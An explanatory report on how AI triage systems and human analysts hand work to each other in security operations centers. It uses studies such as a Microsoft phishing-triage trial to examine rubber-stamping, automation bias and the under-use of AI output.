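# Designing handoffs between AI systems and human analysts in security operations

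## Security operations and the two ways a handoff fails

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's computers and networks, investigates signs of attack and responds to real attacks. Detection tools send the team alerts about activity that may be an attack. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and for decades people have sorted them by hand or with fixed rules. AI systems now do part of the sorting, and some also investigate alerts and propose responses, while human analysts review the results. A handoff is the point where the AI passes an alert, a finding or a proposed action to a person. It can fail because the analyst approves the AI's output without properly checking it, or because the analyst disregards useful output.

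### One alert, from detection to response

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research computing center at the University of Illinois, has a SOC of nine people. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reconstructed one of its break-ins almost minute by minute. At 03:42 on November 10, 2021, an attacker got into a database server where one username had no password. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to the server and used it to scan 250 outside machines within five seconds. The break-in had set off no alerts, and the first one came from the scanning.

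Detection of this sort relies on rules that people write. Many organizations add machine-learning models that learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes this practice and its weakness, which is that the model's picture of normal activity is only as complete as the data behind it.

The next step is triage, the first decision about whether to close an alert or investigate it further. Junior analysts usually make this decision. At NCSA, an analyst recognized the attack at 07:11, nearly three and a half hours after the first alert. By then the attack had produced 1,101 alerts. The network tool produced 17,839 alerts in total that day.

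*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys what AI does from this point on. Some systems use a classifier trained on analysts' past decisions to filter out alerts that are very likely benign before anyone sees them. Others rank the remaining queue by combining each alert's severity with the importance of the machine, the user's past behavior and outside reports about current threats.

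Investigation establishes what happened, which machines were affected and how the attacker got in. Correlation software groups related alerts into one incident, and could have combined NCSA's 1,101 alerts into a single case. Agents built on large language models go further. They fetch the history of the machine and the user, query logs, run suspicious files in an isolated environment and write up the findings. This work is slow for people. In a user study in *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on one such system, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for a single high-severity alert.

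Response means acting on the finding, for instance by blocking an address or disconnecting a machine. The stages do not always run in order. The NCSA analyst disconnected the server at 07:11, about an hour before outside vendors confirmed that one of the downloaded files was malicious. Software can respond too. Ndichu and colleagues describe platforms that close an alert, send it to a person or contain the machine, depending on the AI's confidence.

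Many systems exist, but how well they work in a real SOC is much less certain. Only nine of the survey's 87 core studies used real SOC alerts or a live deployment. Four of those nine involved people who also wrote the survey, who disclose this and had uninvolved colleagues grade those papers. The other 78 studies rest on public benchmarks, simulations or very limited data. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work, so a person still has to be involved, and designers have to decide where in the process.

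### Five handoffs

Work passes between the AI and the analyst at five points:

1. A verdict to review. The AI has judged an alert malicious or benign, and an analyst accepts or changes that verdict before it becomes the disposition, the final decision on record.
2. A case escalated because the AI is unsure. Its confidence falls below a set threshold, so the analyst receives an open question with no answer attached.
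3. An action to approve. The AI proposes to disconnect a server, say, and nothing happens until an analyst agrees.
4. A correction handed back. The analyst marks a particular verdict or finding as wrong and gives the reason.
5. A standing instruction handed back. The analyst sets a rule for future alerts, such as "treat scans from this address as our own testing".

The hand-backs exist because judging an alert often depends on local knowledge. The most persistent apparent attacker in NCSA's logs, active on 573 days, was a test scanner that a member of the SOC had set up and never documented, so no general model could have known what it was. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the AI as an apprentice. Analysts give it guidance or refute its answers with reasons, and a separate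 learning process stores the lesson for later use. The paper presents a vision with a preliminary case study, so it is too early to say how well the AI retains these lessons.

A correction and a standing instruction carry different risks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) distinguishes triage, which acts on the alerts a detection rule produces, from narrowing the rule, which acts permanently. Closing one alert from the test scanner affects only that alert, but silencing the scanner's address would also suppress later alerts if an intruder took over the scanner.

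### Approving an action, or supervising it

With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself within limits that people set in advance, while a person supervises and can veto or halt it. According to Ghanem, most disputes about "human oversight" are about which of these two people mean, and the answer should depend on the action. Supervision suits blocking an address for a limited time, because the block expires, but isolating a production machine with no tested way to restore it calls for approval.

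The NCSA break-in involved something like both. Between 03:37 and 03:59 the attacker also scanned at least 35 machines inside the center, and an automatic system blocked the scanning without waiting for approval, using conservative rules the SOC had set. (The system was a rule engine, not AI, but the division of authority is the same.) Disconnecting the compromised server had to wait for a person, and the attacker kept using it in the meantime. Requiring approval delays the response, while supervision lets a wrong action take effect before anyone can object.

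Ghanem argues that when volumes are high, auditing a sample of actions afterwards would catch more errors than requiring approval beforehand, because people who must approve a stream of actions stop examining them. Ghanem proposes a way to test this hypothesis but reports no experiment.

### The same screen, two failures

Rubber-stamping means approving the AI's output without checking it well enough to catch an error. Under-use means ignoring, redoing or rejecting AI output that would have improved the decision. A hypothetical alert shows how small the difference between the two can be.

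Suppose a detection tool flags a script that ran at 02:10 on an accountant's laptop and contacted an outside address. The analyst's screen shows one line from the AI, "Benign, 94% confidence: matches the backup vendor's update script", above an Accept button and a link to the logs.

In one version of the story, an attacker has renamed a malicious script to look like the vendor's. The logs behind the link would show that the file lacks the vendor's digital signature. But the analyst has accepted forty such verdicts since midnight, all apparently correct, and accepts this one in five seconds, so the SOC closes the alert on a real attack.

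In the other version, the script is genuine, but the analyst ignores the AI's verdict because they remember a bad one from last month. After fifteen minutes in the logs, the analyst still doesn't recognize the outside address and escalates the laptop to a senior colleague as a probable compromise. The AI was right, and two people in the SOC have spent time investigating a software update.

The screen is identical in both versions. It shows a conclusion and a number but not the signature, the one fact that distinguishes the attack from the update, so the analyst decides based on their existing attitude to the tool. Ndichu and colleagues make the general point that opaque AI decisions invite over-trust or under-trust.

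Rubber-stamping is a failure to check, whatever the outcome. An analyst who spent five seconds on the genuine script before clicking would also have been rubber-stamping. The disposition would have been right by luck, and the SOC's records would show it as correct. Similarly, opening the logs on the attacker's script is the analyst's job, so it is not under-use, however long it takes.

### What rare attacks do to review

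A reviewer can miss a real attack by judging it benign (a false negative) or raise a false alarm by judging harmless activity malicious (a false positive). How often each error occurs depends on the AI, the analyst, and the base rate, which is the share of alerts that are real attacks.

Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large environment in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. That environment is again NCSA, where Yang and colleagues counted 1,114 such alerts among 14,429,534 over 578 days. The figure covers only network alerts at a single research center with an unusually open network. It also counts alerts rather than attacks, and 1,101 of the 1,114 came from the one database break-in described above, while two other attacks produced the remaining 13.

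An AI that is better than most might give the right verdict on 99% of attack alerts and 99% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for a million alerts at the 0.01% base rate.

| AI's verdict | Linked to a true attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 9,999 (false alarms) | 10,098 |
| Benign | 1 (missed) | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 (0.01%) | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

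Of the 10,098 alerts that the AI flags as malicious, only 99 are attacks, or about one in a hundred. An analyst who reviews them will find the AI wrong nearly every time and will learn to dismiss it. Only one of the 989,902 benign verdicts is wrong, so an analyst who reviews those could work for years without seeing an error and will learn to click Accept. The same AI therefore leads to both under-use and rubber-stamping, and both habits are understandable given what the analyst has seen. Overall accuracy does not help in judging the arrangement, because calling every alert benign would be right 99.99% of the time, against 99% for the AI.

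Test results can hide this problem when attacks are much more common in the test data than in the SOC. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) points to a research dataset in which 40% of the cases were attacks. On such data, 98.5% of the malicious verdicts from the AI in the table would be correct, compared with 1% in the SOC.

The base rate also depends on what counts as an attack. At NCSA, another 27% of alerts came from failed attempts, mostly scans, and 49% were what analysts call benign triggers, meaning the detection rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate business reason. The remaining 24% were never explained, so they may include some missed attacks. Yang and colleagues get a base rate of 0.01%, but counting failed attempts as attacks raises it to 27%. A SOC has to choose a definition before it measures its AI or its analysts, because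 reviewing alerts is a very different job at those two rates.

Automatic filtering does not remove the problem. NCSA's blocking system handled 44.9% of alerts without human involvement, but about 13,764 a day remained. Even if every attack alert had been among them, the base rate would have risen to only 0.014%. Other SOCs report far smaller queues. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives roughly 100 alerts a day for the median organization and close to 1,000 for the largest environments. Part of the gap probably exists because SOCs start counting at different stages of filtering.

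Even a careful review of alerts cannot catch an attack that raises none. Four of the eleven successful attacks that NCSA recorded between 2018 and 2022 raised no alerts in the network monitoring tool.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose an analyst misses many attacks. Perhaps the analyst cannot tell attacks from harmless events. Or perhaps the analyst can, but leans towards "benign" whenever there is doubt. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on tasks such as reading radar screens, puts a separate number on each. It starts from two rates:

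H (hit rate) = attacks that the reviewer calls malicious ÷ all attacks

F (false-alarm rate) = harmless alerts that the reviewer calls malicious ÷ all harmless alerts

In the standard version of the theory, which assumes that the evidence for both kinds of alert follows bell curves of equal width, the two quantities are:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means the reviewer is guessing. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards "benign", and a negative c means the reviewer leans towards "malicious".

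An analyst who catches 90% of attacks and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless alerts has a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of zero. A more reluctant colleague who catches 59% and raises false alarms on 1% also has a d′ of about 2.6, but a c of about 1. The two are equally good at telling attacks from harmless alerts, but the reluctant one needs a reason to speak up sooner. Someone who catches 60% and raises false alarms on 40% has a d′ of only 0.5. That person needs better evidence or more training, because urging them to be more suspicious would produce more false alarms along with more hits.

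d′ can mislead when it is used to score analysts who review AI verdicts. An analyst who accepts every verdict from the AI in the table gets its 99% hit rate and 1% false-alarm rate, for a d′ of about 4.7, without reading a single alert. By that measure, this analyst would look like the best reviewer on the team. The analyst's own contribution is visible only on the alerts that the AI got wrong.

Rare attacks may reduce sensitivity itself. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a 2012 study by Dutt and colleagues in which participants judged simulated intrusion alarms. Some trained on alarms of which 52% were real threats, others on alarms of which 12% were. All then judged a set in which 32% were real. Those who had trained at the higher rate caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. A shift in criterion alone would have moved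 both rates in the same direction, so the people who had practiced on rarer threats seem to have ended up with less skill. Even 12%, though, is more than a thousand times the share at NCSA, and nobody knows how large the loss would be in a live queue.

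## When analysts accept wrong AI verdicts

The most direct evidence on rubber-stamping in security work comes from Microsoft, which sells an AI agent that triages the suspicious emails employees report. A large company can receive hundreds or thousands of these reports a week, and most are harmless. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a trial in which 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft triaged such emails, some with the agent's verdicts and some without. The trial deliberately included some wrong verdicts.

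### The design of the Microsoft trial

Each analyst worked through 25 emails and called each one malicious or not malicious, with no going back. A folder for each email held screenshots, the message text, a list of its links and safe copies of its attachments. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
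- The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short explanation of it. The emails that the agent had judged malicious came first.
- The blind group (59) got the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without verdicts or explanations, and did not know that an AI had sorted them.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create the wrong verdicts. To make a wrong benign verdict, Bono reversed the verdict on a malicious email and attached an explanation that would suit a harmless email of the same kind. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 came with an explanation written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

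Each queue had five emails with malicious verdicts, four of them correct, and 20 with benign verdicts, 19 of them correct. The aware group knew from the instructions that malicious verdicts were about 80% correct and benign ones about 95%.

Pay depended on speed as well as accuracy. Analysts earned four points for recognizing an attack and one for recognizing a harmless email, since missing an attack harms a SOC much more than a false alarm does. Bono then multiplied each analyst's percentile for points by their percentile for speed. The top tenth received $85, and anyone who finished in good faith but outside the top 30% received $35.

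### Faster work and more missed attacks

Bono estimates that analysts with the agent find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as analysts without it. The estimate assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and closes every email it judges benign, so analysts see only the rest. With a less accurate agent and more attacks in the mail, the factor falls to 3.1. In both cases, Bono attributes about 83% of the gain to keeping harmless mail away from analysts and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

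In the trial itself, the analysts judged the whole queue, so the results show how they responded to each kind of verdict. The table gives the share of emails they called malicious.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group (saw no verdicts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious (right) | 88% | 82% |
| Attack | Benign (wrong) | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Benign (right) | 14% | 35% |
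| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |

When the agent wrongly called an attack benign, 46% of the aware group (26 of 56 analysts) missed it, compared with 17% of the control group (9 of 52). The control group also missed some of these attacks, so the agent can't have caused every miss in the aware group, but the difference of 29 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance. The attacks with wrong verdicts were no harder to catch than the others, since they came from the same small set of malicious emails and the control group caught about the same share of each.

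A wrong malicious verdict seems to have had less effect. The aware group called 54% of those harmless emails malicious and the control group called 48% malicious, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### The claim about rubber-stamping

Bono concludes that the analysts were not rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts, because the aware group was no more likely than the control group to accept a wrong malicious verdict and spent 53% more time on malicious emails. Bono limits this conclusion to malicious verdicts in the abstract, but writes in the discussion at the end of the paper that analysts "do not simply 'rubber stamp' agent verdicts". The trial's results for benign verdicts suggest the opposite, and Bono concedes in the paper's next paragraph that the aware group was less diligent about them.

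Even the narrower claim rests on limited data, because each analyst saw only one wrong malicious verdict, leaving 56 answers to compare with 52. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −13 to +25 percentage points, so the effect could be almost as large as the one for benign verdicts. The harmless emails with wrong verdicts may also have looked more suspicious than the other harmless emails, since the control group called 48% of them malicious without prompting, compared with 35% of the others.

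The extra time is also hard to interpret. The aware group spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, and the control group spent 1.9. (Bono's table gives these figures in seconds, but the totals only add up in minutes.) The aware group met four of its five attacks among the first five emails, while the control group met them anywhere in the queue. People tend to be slower when a task is new, so the order of the emails may explain some of the difference.

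### A change in criterion

A wrong benign verdict could reduce analysts' sensitivity, or it could shift their criterion towards "benign". Bono does not calculate either, but the published percentages allow a rough calculation for the 20 emails in each queue that had a benign verdict:

Control group: d′ = z(0.83) − z(0.35) = 1.34, and c = −0.28

Aware group: d′ = z(0.54) − z(0.14) = 1.18, and c = +0.49

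The two groups had similar sensitivity, and the gap of 0.16 is well within what chance could produce, since its standard error is about 0.27. The criterion shifted from a slight lean towards "malicious" to a clear lean towards "benign". Someone with the control group's sensitivity who raised false alarms on only 14% of harmless emails would miss about 40% of attacks, so the change in criterion accounts for most of the rise in the miss rate from 17% to 46%.

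The calculation treats each group as a single analyst. Pooling people with different criteria usually makes sensitivity look lower than it is for a typical individual. Each analyst received only one wrong benign verdict, which is too few to calculate the figures individually. Still, if the main effect is on criterion, more training in spotting phishing would probably not help much, because the analysts could already spot it about as well as the control group but wanted more evidence before contradicting the agent.

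Accepting the AI's verdicts was sensible under the rules of Bono's trial. A participant who copied all 25 verdicts without opening an email would have scored 35 out of 40 points, while the published percentages imply averages of about 33 for the aware group and 29 for the control group. The trial had rules against bad-faith answers, but copying would otherwise have been the fastest strategy and one of the most accurate.

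The agent's benign verdicts also reduced false alarms in the aware group. On those 20 emails, its average analyst raised about four fewer false alarms than the control group's and missed 0.29 more attacks. This is a net benefit if a missed attack counts for four points and a false alarm for one, but a net loss if the ratio is above about 14 to one. Many SOCs would set it higher than that.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a similar balance among people checking court cases in which one side never responded to the lawsuit. Reviewers followed some wrong AI recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. Catching most errors can still mean missing nearly half, though, as Microsoft's aware group did when it caught 54%.

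### The verdict or the order of the queue

The aware group differed from the control group in two ways. It saw the agent's verdicts, and its queue was sorted so that five emails, mostly attacks, came before 20 that included only one attack. The control group saw attacks throughout its queue, at a rate of one in five emails.

The order alone could have made the aware group less watchful. An analyst who has seen only harmless mail for half an hour may expect more of the same, with or without a label on the screen. In Dutt and colleagues' experiment on simulated intrusions, people who had practiced on rarer threats later caught fewer of them.

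The blind group had the sorted queue but no verdicts, so any difference between it and the aware group must come from the verdicts and explanations. Bono lists this comparison among the trial's measurements and uses the blind group to break down the gain in productivity, but the published table of right and wrong answers omits that group. The published results therefore don't show how much of the 29 extra percentage points came from the verdicts and how much from the order of the queue.

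The trial has other limits:

- Microsoft tested its own product. The 46% figure might seem to count against the company, but Bono uses it to argue that analysts gain little from reviewing benign verdicts, which is how the product already works. Microsoft's announcement of the agent's general release lists three results (6.5 times as many malicious alerts, 77% better accuracy and 53% more time on real threats), and the missed attacks are not among them.
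- The estimate is imprecise. With one planted miss per analyst, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 46 percentage points.
- The errors were artificial. Bono planted them on emails that the agent had in fact judged correctly. Real errors probably fall more often on emails that are hard for everyone, which could make them harder to catch. On the other hand, a real explanation for a wrong verdict might contain details that give the mistake away, and Bono made sure that the planted ones contained no obvious conflicts.
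- The trial covered one kind of alert. According to Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* page, the same agent now also triages some identity and cloud alerts in a preview version. Those alerts call for different evidence, and an analyst can't judge them by reading an email.

### Pathologists who changed correct answers

In the Microsoft trial, different people worked with and without the AI, so nobody can say which individuals would have caught the attack on their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having the same people judge the same cases twice. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real model, highly accurate on about half the images and wrong by varying amounts on the rest.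 The experts had a 10-second countdown for half of the images in each round.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumor cells that a common DNA test requires. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38. The AI still made the estimates more accurate on average. Without the countdown, for instance, it reduced the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. So a tool can improve average accuracy and still introduce slightly more wrong decisions than it corrects.

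The 38 cases are 7% of all assessments, in line with the 6–11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. The 7% is not comparable to Microsoft's 46%, which covers only attacks that the agent got wrong. The pathologists' rate covers all assessments, including those in which the AI could not have led the expert from a right answer to a wrong one, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Their rate would be higher than 7% if it were calculated the same way as Microsoft's.

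Some of the 38 may also have been unrelated to the AI. An expert whose estimates hover around 25% could fall on the other side of that threshold the second time by chance. Measuring this would have required a group that repeated the task without AI.

These reversals were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 each. The errors were bigger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4, but with so few cases and a wide spread in both groups, that difference could be chance. There is firmer evidence that the experts moved further towards the AI's estimate under time pressure, covering 54% of the distance on average rather than 48%. Earlier studies of time pressure had mixed results, and some found that people relied on automation less. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that real pressure in pathology comes from the number of cases waiting, not from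 a timer. Pressure in a SOC also comes from the number of cases waiting.

### Why people follow wrong output

Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. Research on it began with aircraft cockpits, long before language models existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. According to the report, people overlook signs of an error or assume the system's answer is more reliable than their own judgment, and a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias.

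One shortcut is to stop looking for evidence. Benign verdicts may encourage this more than malicious ones, because they give the analyst less to check. Bono reprints two of the agent's explanations. The one for the malicious verdict mentions a fake DocuSign notice and a link to a suspicious domain, both of which an analyst can check. The one for the benign verdict mostly reports that the agent found no evidence of phishing, and checking that means repeating the whole search. The aware group did spend about a quarter less time than the control group on harmless emails, though this difference was not significant. The published results do not show which files the analysts opened, so it is unclear whether they searched less.

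Anchoring is a different process. It affects people who do look at the evidence, because the first answer they see pulls their own answer towards it. Rosbach and colleagues could measure the pull, since their experts gave numbers. Leaving out a constant term, the average result was:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × the expert's own estimate + 0.44 × the AI's estimate

If an expert thinks that 20% of the cells are tumor cells and then sees the AI's figure of 40%, the formula gives a final answer of about 29%, which is above the 25% line. The experts moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was worse than their own, although they moved less. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

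Although a phishing verdict has no halfway point between malicious and benign, the same pull toward the AI's verdict could make analysts demand stronger evidence before they disagree. That would look like the change in criterion in Microsoft's trial. Microsoft's analysts may also have been more exposed to this pull, because the aware group saw the agent's verdict before forming any opinion, whereas the pathologists had already judged every image alone. This is one reason to consider changing when the interface shows the verdict.

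In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a study with 58 participants, non-experts judged emails or network traffic with help from a chatbot. They accepted its suggestions more readily when it sounded confident, whether or not it was right. The evidence is modest because each person judged only two or three cases with the chatbot, and the models (Llama 2 and GPT-4) are now old. Microsoft's agent always sounded confident because it gave a one-word verdict with no indication of which cases were close.

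Tilbury and Flowerday reviewed 48 articles on automation in SOCs for *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (2024). They treat automation bias together with complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. Their recommendations include telling analysts how reliable a tool has been over time and how confident it is in each recommendation. Microsoft did the first of these in its trial. The aware group knew that one benign verdict in 20 was wrong, but this overall error rate didn't help them find the mistake, and almost half of them still missed the attack.

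Tilbury and Flowerday also describe a pressure particular to SOCs. Analysts already have too many alerts, so vendors compete on keeping false alarms low, even though a SOC must not miss attacks. The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to call more of the doubtful alerts benign. If vendors do that, more of the AI's errors will be wrong benign verdicts, which Microsoft's aware group failed to catch far more often than the control group.

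Trust also grows over long runs of correct verdicts, which are likely when attacks are rare. Neither experiment tested this. Microsoft's analysts were using the agent for the first time, for about 50 minutes, and saw on average fewer than ten correct benign verdicts before the wrong one. In a real queue, a run of correct verdicts could last for months. Malamas and Koutras note in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* that few studies of trust in automation have covered security operations.

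Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an AI assistant for a university SOC and studied 108 tickets that six analysts handled with it over about three months. The analysts closed seven tickets as benign after the assistant had labeled them malicious, and settled most of its uncertain cases themselves. But the published counts imply that they kept all 38 of its benign verdicts. The SOC's managers had chosen these experienced analysts partly because they were less likely to overlook the assistant's mistakes. All 38 verdicts may well have been right, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody independently checked them.

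## Why analysts ignore useful AI output

In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts closed seven tickets as benign after the AI assistant had labeled them malicious. They may have been correcting the assistant or ignoring good warnings, and a count of disagreements doesn't distinguish between the two. This makes under-use hard to measure, because an analyst who disregards a poor tool is doing the job well rather than under-using it.

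### Four forms of under-use

Analysts may never open the tool, redo its work from scratch, reject its correct verdicts, or use it privately, outside any workflow the SOC has agreed on. The table shows how each habit appears in the logs and what else could explain the same pattern.

| Form of under-use | What the logs show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Never opening the tool | Analysts record dispositions without expanding the AI's findings | The queue already displays everything they need |
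| Redoing the work | Analysts' queries repeat the AI's, and cases take as long as before | They are checking a fact that could change the decision |
| Rejecting correct verdicts | The disposition contradicts the verdict, and later evidence supports the verdict | Until that evidence arrives, a justified override looks identical |
| Working outside the workflow | Analysts visit AI tools, but the case records don't mention AI | They use the tools for work unrelated to alerts |

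A SOC that tracks only how often analysts disagree with the AI will miss most cases where they ignore useful output, because an analyst who repeats a whole investigation and reaches the AI's verdict is recorded as agreeing with it.

### Using AI outside the workflow

Lack of access to AI tools is rarely the problem. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) reports that 79% of 444 security professionals surveyed by SANS, a security training organization, said their SOC uses AI or machine-learning tools. That total includes 36% who said the tools are part of a defined workflow and 43% who said their SOC uses them without one. The percentages are of respondents rather than SOCs, and the most common role was SOC analyst, with 86 respondents (SANS, 2026).

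Other surveys give different adoption figures, partly because their questions differ. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that 40% of the 250 security leaders and practitioners surveyed run AI in their SOC.

Crowley takes the 43% to mean that analysts use AI individually, with no consistent way to validate the results. The survey question covered only workflow, so the lack of validation is Crowley's inference, though a plausible one. AI arrived quickly, and 38% of respondents use vendors' products without customizing them, which leaves those tools with no obvious place in the SOC's procedures.

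If an analyst gets a correct explanation of a suspicious script from a chatbot but doesn't add it to the case record, the next shift has to work it out again, and nobody can count how often the chatbot is wrong. Private use can also lead to rubber-stamping, because a colleague who doesn't know that a finding came from AI has no particular reason to check it. Crowley worries more about rubber-stamping than about under-use.

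AI is widely used in SOCs, but satisfaction with it is less common. The Hacker News (2026) gives figures from SOC-CMM's 2026 maturity report, which assesses how well developed SOCs are. Of roughly 200 SOCs surveyed between late January and mid-March, about 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, about 19% said good value, and the remaining 71% reported some value or none. These percentages come from a vendor's account of the report, since the article was contributed by Conifers, which sells an AI platform for SOCs. SOC-CMM's own discussion page, *SOC Maturity Report 2026 outcomes* (2026), confirms that the report exists but gives no figures.

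The 71% also combines two very different answers, "some value" and no value, without showing how many SOCs gave each. Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) cites a survey of 500 security professionals, which Rapid7 commissioned, in which 97% report positive outcomes. The combined answers may explain the difference between the two figures, because "some value" is a positive outcome.

Conifers blames the low ratings on AI features that don't share information with one another, and sells a product that connects them. A survey of opinions can't test that explanation. The tools may be poor, in which case analysts who ignore them aren't underusing them. Kohgadai found that 46% of teams that built their own AI tooling have scrapped or replaced it, but it is similarly unclear whether those teams gave up something useful or made a sensible decision. Kohgadai's employer, Prophet Security, sells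 an alternative to in-house tooling.

### Never opening the tool

Some analysts may avoid a tool because they don't want to share the task with it. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) surveyed 720 analysts about who should do the work at two stages of incident response. The analysts favored entirely human or fully automated handling and showed little interest in anything in between. Most handoffs are in between, since the AI does part of the work and a person finishes it.

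Analysts' preferences may not predict their behavior, though, and may change once they have a working tool. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports such a change. In it, 148 security professionals investigated simulated alerts, either by hand or with an AI platform made by Dropzone AI. Those with the AI finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. Afterwards, 94% of participants said their view of AI in cybersecurity had become more positive. The people working by hand also wrote less detailed reports on their second investigation than on their first, while the level of detail in the assisted group's reports was more consistent.

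If these gains carried over to a live SOC, they would give a rough idea of what an analyst loses by never opening the tool. But Dropzone has a stake in the result. The Cloud Security Alliance says its own experts ran the study, while Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn't* describes it as a study by Dropzone.

Neither account mentions any wrong AI output, planted or accidental. If the AI was right throughout, relying on it was always the best strategy, and the study could not distinguish justified trust from uncritical acceptance. The 94% figure also measures how people felt after one session, not whether they kept using the tool or whether their new confidence matched its reliability.

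### Redoing the work

An AI report saves time only if reading and checking it takes less time than investigating the alert from scratch. Suppose an alert takes 15 minutes to investigate by hand. If the AI's report takes three minutes to read and another 12 to confirm in the same logs, the analyst might as well start from the logs. A report that is slow to check therefore encourages analysts either to ignore it or to rubber-stamp it.

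*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* reviews older research on alarms that found something similar. In that research, people who lacked the information to confirm an alarm tended to either obey every alarm or ignore every alarm, both of which were quick.

Frequent false alarms add to the effort of checking. The paper's own experiment, from 2019, measured this with 52 students and IT staff at a US university. Participants judged simulated alerts about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between logins. They could consult a playbook with travel times and advice. Each group had a queue of 50 alerts, with 25 false alarms in one group's queue and 43 in the other's. Nobody told the participants how reliable the alerts were.

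The group with more false alarms took a median of 18.8 minutes, about 40% longer than the other group's 13.4. The median participant's escalations were right 33% of the time in that group, compared with 80% in the other. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real threats they caught.

The fall from 80% to 33% is mostly due to how few real threats the second queue contained, not to worse judgment. The average participant judged about 75% of alerts correctly in both groups. The published averages imply that participants wrongly escalated about 28% of the false alarms in the balanced queue and 23% in the second. Someone who performed like the average participant in the balanced group would have been right in only about 31% of escalations from the second queue.

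The experiment shows that false alarms waste time, but not that they lead people to ignore alerts. One participant in the 86% group described escalating doubtful cases so that no threat would go unnoticed. That is easier to keep up for an hour in a computer lab than for months in a SOC. Some of the older studies found that people respond less to unreliable alarms. People who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to it roughly that often. If analysts behave the same way when only one in a hundred malicious verdicts is right, they will dismiss nearly all of those verdicts.

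### Rejecting correct verdicts

Professional analysts reject some correct verdicts too, as they did with 14% of the agent's correct benign verdicts in Microsoft's trial.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied the problem outside security operations. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education. Participants had up to 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers assigned correct and incorrect advice at random.

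On the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and rejected correct AI advice in 44.4%. For the public, the figures were 9.0% and 45.1%. These figures exaggerate how much more often participants rejected correct advice than followed wrong advice. The rejection measure seems to count every trial in which the advice was correct and the participant did not switch, even if the participant had already given the right answer. The cadets' 516 trials are close to the number expected for all their easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), not just those in which the advice contradicted them.

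The cadets' figures can be roughly corrected. About half of their 516 trials should have come with correct advice, and they had identified 77% of aircraft correctly during practice. If they were equally accurate on the easier rounds, correct advice contradicted them about 59 times, and they kept their wrong answer in about 30 of those cases, or half. On the same assumptions, they gave up a right answer in about 10% of the cases where wrong advice contradicted it. Rejecting correct advice still appears to be the more common mistake, but the estimate depends heavily on how accurate their first answers were.

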